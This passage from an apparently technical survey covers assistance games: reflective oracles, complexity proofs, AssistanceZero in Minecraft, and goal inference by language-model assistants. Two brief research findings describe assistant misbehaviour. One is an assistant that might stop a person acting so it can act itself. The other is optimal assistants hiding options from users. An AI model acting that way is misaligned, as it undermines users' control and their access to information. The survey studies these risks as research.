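Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof that Bayesian learners with a shared reflective oracle satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in known repeated games. If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that they converge to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always chooses heads. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each begins with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever, so neither tests this belief. Thompson sampling avoids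 this problem by drawing one hypothesis at random from the player's current beliefs, acting on it for a while, and then drawing again. Players who do this converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even in unknown games.

### What "limit computable" provides

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each query that converges to the right answer. At stage $k$, their program works with a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program in those queries for $k$ steps, checks that the results don't contradict the table, and tries to extend the table to the next query. If no extension passes the check, it backtracks. It revises each entry only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

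However, nobody can tell when an answer has settled, so a designer who stops the program has no bound on the error, no matter how long it has run. The search space is also enormous, with about $10^{30}$ possible tables already at stage 10, although the program doesn't necessarily examine them all.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends these ideas to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis is a program that generates both the agent's own actions and everything it observes. An agent can therefore use its own choices as evidence about similar agents. If two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, each can expect the other to do whatever it does, so both cooperate. Classical game theory recommends defection, since neither choice causes the other.

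Their version of the oracle answers queries about a single predictor's own forecasts, and it leaves out programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them arbitrary outputs. In exchange, all the agents must share the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. If that number is fixed, the agents can fail to converge on a best response even when they have a grain of truth, so the convergence proof requires them to plan further and further ahead.

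Kusum's work shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can also learn rules that cover only part of another agent's behaviour. For example, it can learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before, even when the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal predictor, can fail to learn this pattern. Similarly, a robot might learn that a person always fetches a plate after taking bread, without being able to predict when she will take bread.

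### Whose oracle?

For a designer, the main result is that mutual modelling between equals can be defined consistently. Two agents can each have correct beliefs about the other, with no bottom level to the recursion and no contradiction. But none of this work provides an algorithm a machine could use in practice to reach that state.

It also assumes that all the agents use the same oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a form of "precomputed consistency". In the kitchen, the person could begin with bread to signal a sandwich and with meat to signal soup, or the other way round. Either convention works if she and the robot both follow it, and a shared oracle would determine which one they follow. If they used different oracles, both could reason perfectly and still make the wrong meal. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, though they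 suggest it might be a reasonable model of members of a common culture.

A trained neural network may be a partial substitute. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a network trained on records of agents predicting each other returns a prediction directly, without simulating anyone. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) proves that agents with predictive models have a fixed point at which no agent could better fit the histories they jointly produce by changing its own mixture of models. When a network's predictions are poor, a few steps of explicit "I think that you think" reasoning may improve them, though these steps add computation and no new information about the other agent. Meulemans and colleagues expect any such approximation to lose the grain of truth, and leave open how quickly its predictions would worsen as a result.

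## How hard is it to solve an assistance game exactly?

In an assistance game, the person and the robot can avoid the infinite regress of beliefs without an oracle if they agree on their policies before the game starts. Planning then becomes a problem for a single agent, because only the person has private information. In the worst case this problem is as hard as an ordinary POMDP, but no harder. It becomes much harder if the robot also has private information.

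### The formal definition

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues define the game as a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the person's and the robot's sets of actions. $T(s,a^H,a^R,s')$ is the probability that these actions lead from $s$ to $s'$. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward both players receive, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Both players know $P_0$, the probability of each starting state and parameter.

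The game starts with a randomly drawn state and parameter θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. The person's policy can depend on θ and on all the states and actions so far. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions, so it can't use the rewards to work out θ. An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

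### A coordinator who doesn't know the recipe

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find such a pair using the imaginary coordinator described earlier, who sees only the information all the agents share and gives each agent a prescription. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) illustrates the method with two controllers who each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each controller has 16 strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who sees the shared bit can solve a separate problem for each of its two values. Each problem has 16 pairs of prescriptions, so there are only 32 pairs to compare.

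In an assistance game, the robot has no private information, so its prescription is just an action. The person's only private information is θ, so her prescription is a decision rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the kitchen example, the coordinator might prescribe the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" to the person and the action "meat" to the robot.

The coordinator doesn't know θ and therefore faces a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, its action is the pair $(\delta, a^R)$, and it observes the person's action and the next state. If $b(\theta)$ is the belief before she acts, the belief afterwards is

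$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta)=a^H]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta')=a^H]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The update discards every θ for which the rule prescribed a different action. With the rule above, bread rules out soup at once. With ten recipes and four actions, a rule can divide the recipes into at most four groups, so the robot may need several steps to find the right one.

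Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match the reward of any policy pair in the game. It follows that in some optimal pair, the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's policy depends only on those and θ itself.

### Why the regress stops

Each player can do the coordinator's calculations itself, so the person doesn't have to guess what the robot believes. She can calculate $b$ from the prior, the agreed rules and the actions both have seen. The robot knows she gets the same answer, she knows that it knows this, and so on. The hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs reduces to one list of probabilities for θ.

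This works only if they agree before she learns θ. A decision rule also covers the recipes she doesn't want, and the robot can't interpret bread without knowing what she would have done if she had wanted soup. If she chose her rule after learning the recipe, her choice could depend on the recipe, and the robot wouldn't know which rule she was following.

They also need the agreement because several rules may be equally good. Suppose the kitchen game lasts two steps, an extra ingredient spoils the meal, and the robot starts with meat. Here are two possible conventions for the person's first action.

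| | Wants a sandwich | Wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Convention A | Bread | Tomatoes |
| Convention B | Nothing | Bread |

Either convention lets them finish the right meal in the second step. But if she follows A and the robot follows B, it will take bread to mean soup and ruin her sandwich.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this limitation. They distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from solving the game in practice, where the players also have to coordinate, and they call programming both players to follow a set policy "clearly infeasible in reality". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies tasks where both players can independently find the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. In these tasks, the robot can learn the goal in a single step.

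### How much does the reduction save?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduction as an exponential saving compared with a general Dec-POMDP. In a Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state includes each agent's private history, so the number of hidden states can grow exponentially with the horizon. In an assistance game, that number stays at $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ however long the game lasts.

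The paper contrasts the reduced problem with a NEXP-hard bound that comes from treating the game as a Dec-POMDP. But translating assistance games into Dec-POMDPs shows only that they are no harder than Dec-POMDPs, not that they are NEXP-hard. The reduction saves computation for someone who would otherwise run a general Dec-POMDP algorithm, but nobody had proved that such an algorithm was necessary.

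The reduction also makes the set of actions much larger. The coordinator has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

actions to choose from. In the kitchen, where each player has four actions, this is $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ for two recipes and $4^{10} \times 4 = 4{,}194{,}304$ for ten. A table with an entry for every action can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the game. This means that one can't conclude that assistance games are in PSPACE just because POMDPs are.

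A direct argument does establish it, using the same kind of recursion as for POMDPs. Let $w(\theta)$ be the probability that the parameter is θ and that the game has gone as it has so far, given the choices made. With $h$ steps left, the best attainable reward, weighted by the probability of getting this far, is

$$V_h(s,w) = \max_{a^R,\,\delta} \Big[ \sum_\theta w(\theta)\, R(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H,\,s'} V_{h-1}(s', w_{a^H,s'}) \Big]$$

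with $V_0 = 0$. The new weight $w_{a^H,s'}(\theta)$ is $w(\theta)\,T(s,a^H,a^R,s')$ if $\delta(\theta) = a^H$, and 0 otherwise.

As with a POMDP, a computer can evaluate this branch by branch, storing only the current path. There are over a million rules for ten recipes, but each rule is a list of only ten actions, so the computer can generate them one at a time instead of storing them all. Memory stays polynomial as long as the horizon is short, but time is still exponential.

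Assistance games are also at least as hard as POMDPs in the worst case. The following game shows why. The robot and a fair coin take turns setting a row of switches. The person's secret θ is one condition from a list, such as "switch 2 is on, switch 5 is off, or switch 7 is on". After each switch is set, she can end the game or let it continue. She and the robot score 1 if she ends the game when the latest switch meets her condition, and 0 otherwise.

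The pair can be certain of scoring 1 only if the robot has a strategy that meets every condition on the list, whatever the coin does. The person can't steer the robot towards her own condition, because what the robot sees from her is the same for every condition until she ends the game. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and the game's tables are short because the state only has to record the latest switch. Exact planning over a short horizon is therefore PSPACE-complete for assistance games, as it is for POMDPs.

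### Working out her reply to the robot's plan

The coordinator had so many possible actions that only the smallest assistance games were manageable in practice. In 2018, Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the decision rules.

Their method starts from a plan for the robot. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ to take now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the person might take. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ be the expected reward if the robot follows $\sigma$ and the person responds as well as she can. With the plan fixed, the value of each of her actions from the next step onwards is

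$$Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta)$$

She knows both $s$ and θ, so she can simply choose the best action. The Bellman update, the step that calculates the value of a plan from the values of the plans that may follow it, becomes

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = r(s,\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma)$$

where the reward $r$ depends only on the state and θ.

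This gives the same answer as searching through all the decision rules because

$$\max_\delta \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H(s,\theta,\delta(\theta),\sigma) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma)$$

A rule can assign a different action to each recipe, and once the robot's plan is fixed, the human's choice for one recipe doesn't affect the outcome for another, so the planner can evaluate her actions for each recipe separately. For ten recipes and four actions, it calculates 40 values instead of comparing 1,048,576 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that planning with this update still finds an optimal policy, and that it reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor on the order of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

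The two-step kitchen shows how the update works. Suppose the robot plans to start with meat, then add tomatoes if the person has prepared tomatoes, and bread otherwise. The table shows the undiscounted reward for each of her first actions if she plays the second step as well as possible.

| Her first action | Wants a sandwich | Wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
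| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

She has to start with tomatoes to make soup. Bread is also an ingredient of soup, but starting with it would lead this robot to add more bread. She therefore chooses an action that informs the robot, even though the model has no separate reward for teaching.

Malik and colleagues compared the standard and modified updates on a version of the kitchen with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
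|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

On a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard method for three recipes. With three actions per player, it reduces the number of options at each step by a factor of only 27, so the rest of the speedup presumably comes from not having to compare and discard the extra plans that the standard method generates.

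Extra ingredients slowed both methods much more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The robot's plan needs a continuation for every action the person might take. With three actions, this gives about 1.6 million three-step plans before any pruning, compared with the trillions counted earlier for four actions. The experiments also included approximate methods, and one problem had about $10^{10}$ states.

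Finding the robot's best plan can be hard even in a two-step game. Suppose the person makes one of several gestures, and the robot then fetches one of many baskets of ingredients, each suitable for some recipes. The best plan assigns a basket to each gesture so that the chosen baskets together cover as many recipes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Once the baskets are chosen, finding the person's best gesture for each recipe is easy, and the modified update speeds up this part.

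In Malik and colleagues' solution for two recipes, the robot starts by preparing meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would make no sense if she were cooking alone, but the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. In the two-step example above, preparing bread would have worked just as well, so her choice between bread and doing nothing is a convention. Malik and colleagues also tested a pair in which the person picked ingredients as if alone and the robot interpreted her choices on that basis. That pair failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while the optimal pair always succeeded.

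The update can also handle a person who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum over her actions with an average weighted by how likely she is to take each one. The planner requires these probabilities, and they must depend on her Q-values, which are the expected rewards of her actions given the robot's plan.

### A person who doesn't adapt

Planning might be easier if the person didn't respond to the robot's plan. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) classifies assistance problems by whose policy the designer already knows. If the designer knows the user's policy, the problem is again a single-agent one. The designer faces the full two-agent problem only when both policies are unknown.

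Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied the case of a known user in detail. In their hidden-goal MDP, a person and an assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and the person's actions but not her goal. Her policy gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state and her goal, and it need not be a good policy. Only the goal is hidden, and it never changes, which looks like a severe restriction on a POMDP.

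Nevertheless, Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This is surprising because POMDPs with predictable effects are only NP-complete. In a hidden-goal MDP, the person's random choices can take the place of random events in the environment. The proof uses a case like the switch game, in which the person sets her switches at random and gives the assistant no useful information about her condition until the end. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with those likely to arise in practice, where people's actions usually reveal something about their goals.

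They therefore defined a more restricted model, the helper-action MDP. For each action the person can take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to walk through or offering a shortcut to the folder she wants. She accepts the help whenever the matching action suits her goal. Each accepted offer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong offer carries no penalty.

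This is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple rule performs well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with what the person has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each time the person refuses, the total prior probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half. If the offer suited goals with at least half of the probability, the refusal eliminates those goals. If it suited less than half, the action she took instead also suits less than half, and only the goals it suits can remain.

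With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant therefore makes at most nine wrong offers before it finds the right one. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goals in bits, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. In some helper-action MDPs, no assistant can bring this number below half the logarithm of the number of goals.

Some assistance games can also be solved exactly. If only one action suits each goal in each state, the simple rule earns the highest possible expected reward. If the environment is also predictable, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the policy that makes the fewest wrong offers in the worst case. Finding that policy becomes NP-complete if a fixed number of different actions may suit the same goal, as when two routes to a room are equally short.

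These results assume that the person acts the same way whatever the robot plans to do. If the robot would misunderstand her starting with bread, she can't start with tomatoes instead to prevent that, so this model leaves out the teaching that appears in an assistance game.

### When the robot also has private information

The methods for assistance games rely on the person knowing everything the robot knows. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In a partially observable assistance game, the person still knows θ, but each player receives its own observations of the world and may not see the other's. Emmons and colleagues note that these games are equivalent to two-agent Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard.

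The game remains this hard to solve even when the robot already knows what the person wants. In that case θ has only one possible value, but the game can still be any two-agent Dec-POMDP.

A coordinator can still plan for both players, but the robot's prescription must now cover everything the robot might privately have seen, so the number of prescriptions explodes as it did in the tiger problem. The modified Bellman update also stops working, because it calculates the person's best action from the plan the robot is following, and she can't tell which part of the plan the robot has reached when that depends on observations she hasn't seen.

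If the robot has no private observations, a computer can solve a one-step assistance game in polynomial time by finding the best response to each robot action for each θ and comparing the totals. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) cites a 1985 proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that even the one-step problem is NP-hard when both agents have private observations. It also shows that planning remains NP-hard if the agents share all their observations with a one-step delay.

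Some of the reduction in computation remains when neither player sees the full state, as long as one of them knows everything the other knows. *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) studies two-agent teams in which one agent also has access to what the other sees and does. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to chains of command in which each agent knows everything its subordinates know. At each planning step, once the plan for later steps is fixed, the planner can choose the best action for each private history separately. This makes the running time exponential in the horizon instead of doubly exponential. In the kitchen example, the result could apply even if both players had a poor view of the counter, provided the person could see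 the robot's camera feed.

Private information can also change what an optimal assistant does. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a user lists the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can influence her only by hiding entries from the list. The best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. If she knows this policy, she can infer from the shorter list which versions will work, but otherwise she has less information than before.

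Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal policy pair requires the assistant to withhold information in this way. The assistant never has to if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty. Such messages would also let her know everything the assistant knows, as in the easier cases above. But Emmons and colleagues point out that reading messages takes people time and effort, and that people and assistants may not always understand each other. As before, the worst-case complexity is no lower when messages carry a penalty.

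## Can assistance games be solved approximately?

Every known method for solving assistance games exactly takes exponential time in the worst case, so a designer may have to settle for policies that do fairly well. For games made up of many short exchanges, there is now a proof of how close a fast algorithm can get to the best policy. Longer tasks have no such guarantee, but a trained assistant has done well in a game with far more possible goals than any planner could list.

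### Six recipes and two gestures

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that lasts $T$ rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ that only she can see, and which may change from round to round. She takes one action, the assistant sees it and responds with its own, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1.

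Let $\pi_H$ be her rule for choosing an action given her preference, and $\pi_A$ the assistant's rule for replying to it. Assistance regret compares what the two earned with what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned on the same preferences:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_{H,t}, \pi_{A,t}; \theta_t)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the share of the best reward that counts as success. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the two earn at least that share.

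The earlier game with gestures and baskets has this form. Suppose there are six equally common recipes, the person can make two gestures, and the robot can fetch one of three baskets.

| Basket | Recipes it suits |
|---|---|
| Red | 1, 2, 3 |
| Blue | 4, 5, 6 |
| Green | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The person has $2^6$ possible rules and the robot has $3^2$, which makes 576 pairs. With 30 recipes, ten gestures and ten baskets, there would be $10^{40}$ pairs. As before, though, the planner only has to choose two baskets that together suit the most recipes, and red and blue suit all six.

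A planner that picks one basket at a time would start with green, which suits four recipes, and then add red or blue for a total of five. Blue alone suits three recipes, but it adds only one after green. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that these diminishing returns, known as submodularity, occur in every game of this type, even when the person's action affects the reward directly. Fast algorithms for submodular problems can guarantee a fixed share of the best result.

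The algorithm they use first lets each gesture stand for a mixture of baskets, because the best mixture is easy to compute. Suppose both gestures stand for half of red and half of blue. The halves add up to one whole suitable basket for every recipe, so the mixture looks perfect. But the robot has to fetch a real basket. If it draws one for each gesture at random, it draws the same basket twice half the time, and only three recipes are covered. The average is 4.5 recipes out of six, or 75%. With $k$ gestures that each stand for $1/k$ of a suitable basket, the chance of covering a recipe is

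$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

This is 75% for two gestures and 65% for ten, and it never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", and most theorists expect it to be smaller than NP. The proof relies on Feige's 1998 result that it is NP-hard to distinguish coverage problems where $k$ sets cover everything from ones where no $k$ sets cover much more than 63%. A learning algorithm that guaranteed more than 63% could distinguish the two cases, because one could run it on the matching assistance game and measure how much its policies earn.

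In the game with six recipes, of course, a planner can simply try all nine of the robot's rules.

### Learning without a common plan

The person and the assistant can reach the 63% share even if they learn separately. In the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person's algorithm uses her past preferences to work out a good pair of rules, one for each player, and follows hers. The assistant doesn't see these rules. For each gesture, it tracks the rewards from each basket and learns which one to fetch.

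Whenever the person's algorithm changes its plan, the assistant must learn by trial and error what her gestures now mean. Over $T$ rounds with $p$ changes of plan, the total reward lost is on the order of $\sqrt{Tp}$. Her algorithm therefore changes plan only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, which keeps the loss to about $T^{3/4}$. If the two agree on a code beforehand, she can spell out each new plan in a string of gestures, and the loss falls to about $T^{1/2}$. The robot in the example has nine possible rules, so four gestures are enough to name one. Over 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $T^{1/2}$ is 100, though the bounds also include factors for the number of actions.

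Unlike the robot in the original assistance game, the assistant here sees its reward after every round and learns from it. The method requires even more of the person, who has to know the reward for every combination of actions and run the more complicated of the two algorithms. Real people don't choose their gestures this way, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to an assistant paired with an ordinary person.

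The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts. It can fail if an adversary picks each preference after seeing everything the two players have done. Consider a game with ten preferences and nine gestures, in which the players score only if the assistant identifies the preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the adversary can always find a preference that the assistant will identify at most half the time. The best fixed pair of rules would ignore the rarest preference and succeed in at least 90% of rounds. Even 63% of that is about 57%, so the players' total score falls further below the guaranteed level with every round. A person's tastes may well depend on what the assistant cooked yesterday, but they are unlikely to change in the way that makes learning hardest.

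Each round consists of a single exchange. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens in longer tasks where one preference lasts throughout, or when the assistant also has private information. The running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which helps little when that number is huge, as it is when a preference is something like the design of a house.

### Helping to build a house

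*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a task of that size in Minecraft, a block-building video game. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, but only the person can see the blueprint. Each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward, and doing so incorrectly subtracts 1. There are more than 20,000 possible actions. The goal is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

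Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the person, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They trained the model to imitate five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included a human helper.

They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. The resulting assistant barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, and its reward also depends on what the person does. This makes the reward a noisy signal, and the clearest thing the assistant can learn from it is to place no blocks.

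AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In an assistance game, the goal is hidden, so the search can't calculate the reward for a move and the network has to predict the reward instead.

1. **Predict the goal.** The network reads the history of the game and gives a probability for each block type at each location.
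2. **Predict the person.** It also gives a probability for each action she might take next.
3. **Search.** The program simulates many possible continuations. At each step it picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws an action for the person, and estimates the reward from the predicted goal. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value of the rest of the game.
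4. **Learn.** Training adjusts the network to choose the actions that the search favoured, and to predict the goals, human actions and rewards that actually occurred.

The network predicts the goal using 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of the 1,100 locations, instead of one probability for each of $10^{400}$ blueprints. These probabilities leave out how the blocks depend on each other, but they are enough to calculate the immediate reward for placing a block, which depends only on what belongs in that location. When the person's next action reveals more about the house, the network predicts the contents of every location again.

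The table shows the results over 1,000 games with houses not used in training. The same human model played the person in every game.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO learned only from the rewards for its own actions, with extra encouragement to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting so that it could act instead.

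*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes planning over beliefs as intractable for an assistant that has to respond at run time. AssistanceZero used search during training, but did just as well afterwards when the network chose actions directly. It still needed memory, because a version without it made no net progress on the house, with mistakes slightly outweighing correct blocks.

### From a model to real people

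An assistant that works well with a simulated person may not work with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior. Models that planned almost perfectly built much faster than people, predicted people's actions badly, and produced the least helpful assistants. Models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with search and completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

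For the final tests, they trained AssistanceZero with this model and compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, a method similar to the first stage of turning a language model into a chatbot. In simulation, AssistanceZero cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179, while the imitating assistant cut them only to 241.

They then ran a study with 16 participants, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, each participant built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human player, in random order and without knowing which helper was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed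 by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as when it removed the remaining wrong blocks after a participant had removed one or two.

The study was small, and the researchers gave every participant an exact blueprint, while people who want help often have a vaguer idea of what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training chatbots, because it is hard to judge a single action in the game, such as a step to the left, on its own.

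### Why $10^{400}$ goals were manageable

AssistanceZero doesn't contradict the worst-case results, because houses are far from the worst case. Their walls continue and their roofs follow patterns, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. If every location held a random block type, the assistant could learn nothing about the next block from the person's first hundred, and nine out of ten guesses would be wrong. There would be even more possible goals, but the main difficulty would be that the person's actions no longer helped to predict her goal, as in the switch game.

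Wrong predictions also do limited harm in the Minecraft game, because some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, and either player can remove a misplaced block. In a task that one early mistake could ruin, predictions of the same quality might be of little use.

AssistanceZero also finds only an approximate solution, with no guarantee like the 63% for single exchanges. Nobody knows the best possible score in this game, but the expert's higher rating suggests there is room for improvement.

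Finally, the assistant learns a response to a fixed model of the person instead of solving the game for both players. The simulated person has a goal but no explicit beliefs about what the assistant has inferred, so there is almost no recursion. She may have picked up some signalling habits from the sessions with a human helper, but she can't invent new signals for this assistant. Two players who planned together might do better. Fixing the person's behaviour is not enough to make the problem easy, since Fern and colleagues proved that helping a fixed person is still PSPACE-complete. The structure of the houses is therefore probably a large part of why the method works.

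### Goals expressed in language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Later systems borrow parts of this idea but mostly use existing language models to reason about goals during the conversation.

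*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) allows goals to change. Someone planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The system, called GOOD, uses a language model to propose possible sets of goals, compares them in pairs to see which fits the conversation better, and drops the unlikely ones. Ma and colleagues say exact inference is intractable here, and they do not claim that their method is optimal or converges.

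In tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, mostly with simulated users and with language models as judges, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals. In a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, coming up with the right answer was harder than picking it from a list. When the list of 20 candidates included the right answer, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods.

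*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when an assistant should ask a question. The assistant keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the user's answer and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time and effort.

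Suppose that in the kitchen the right meal is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.1. At even odds between the two recipes, acting at once is worth 0.5, while asking and then acting is worth 0.9. If the robot is 95% sure, acting at once is worth 0.95, so it shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't ask at even odds if the person can correct a wrong start at a loss of 0.1, because she would have to do so only half the time, making acting at once worth 0.95 again.

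In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR used examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied 50% to 52%. It looks only one question ahead, so it assigns no value to a question that is useful only when combined with a second one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

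*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that training usually relies on language models to simulate users, and examines how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people.

Language models without such methods often act too soon. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests from a simulated user, let them ask questions before committing to a task, and tested whether they could pick out the intended task from 15 candidates. On average, the models succeeded 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks, compared with 7% for guessing. People reached 48% in a comparison study. GPT-5.4 typically committed after one or two exchanges. Dai and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning, but more reasoning may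 not stop them from committing early, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings.

Another approach avoids computing beliefs about θ by not inferring the goal at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, their ability to bring about the changes they want. In the kitchen, such a robot might prepare the meat, which both recipes need, and leave the rest to the person. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. However, an assistant that never learns what someone wants can't finish the job for them.

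## How do level-k models stop the recursion, and do people reason that way?

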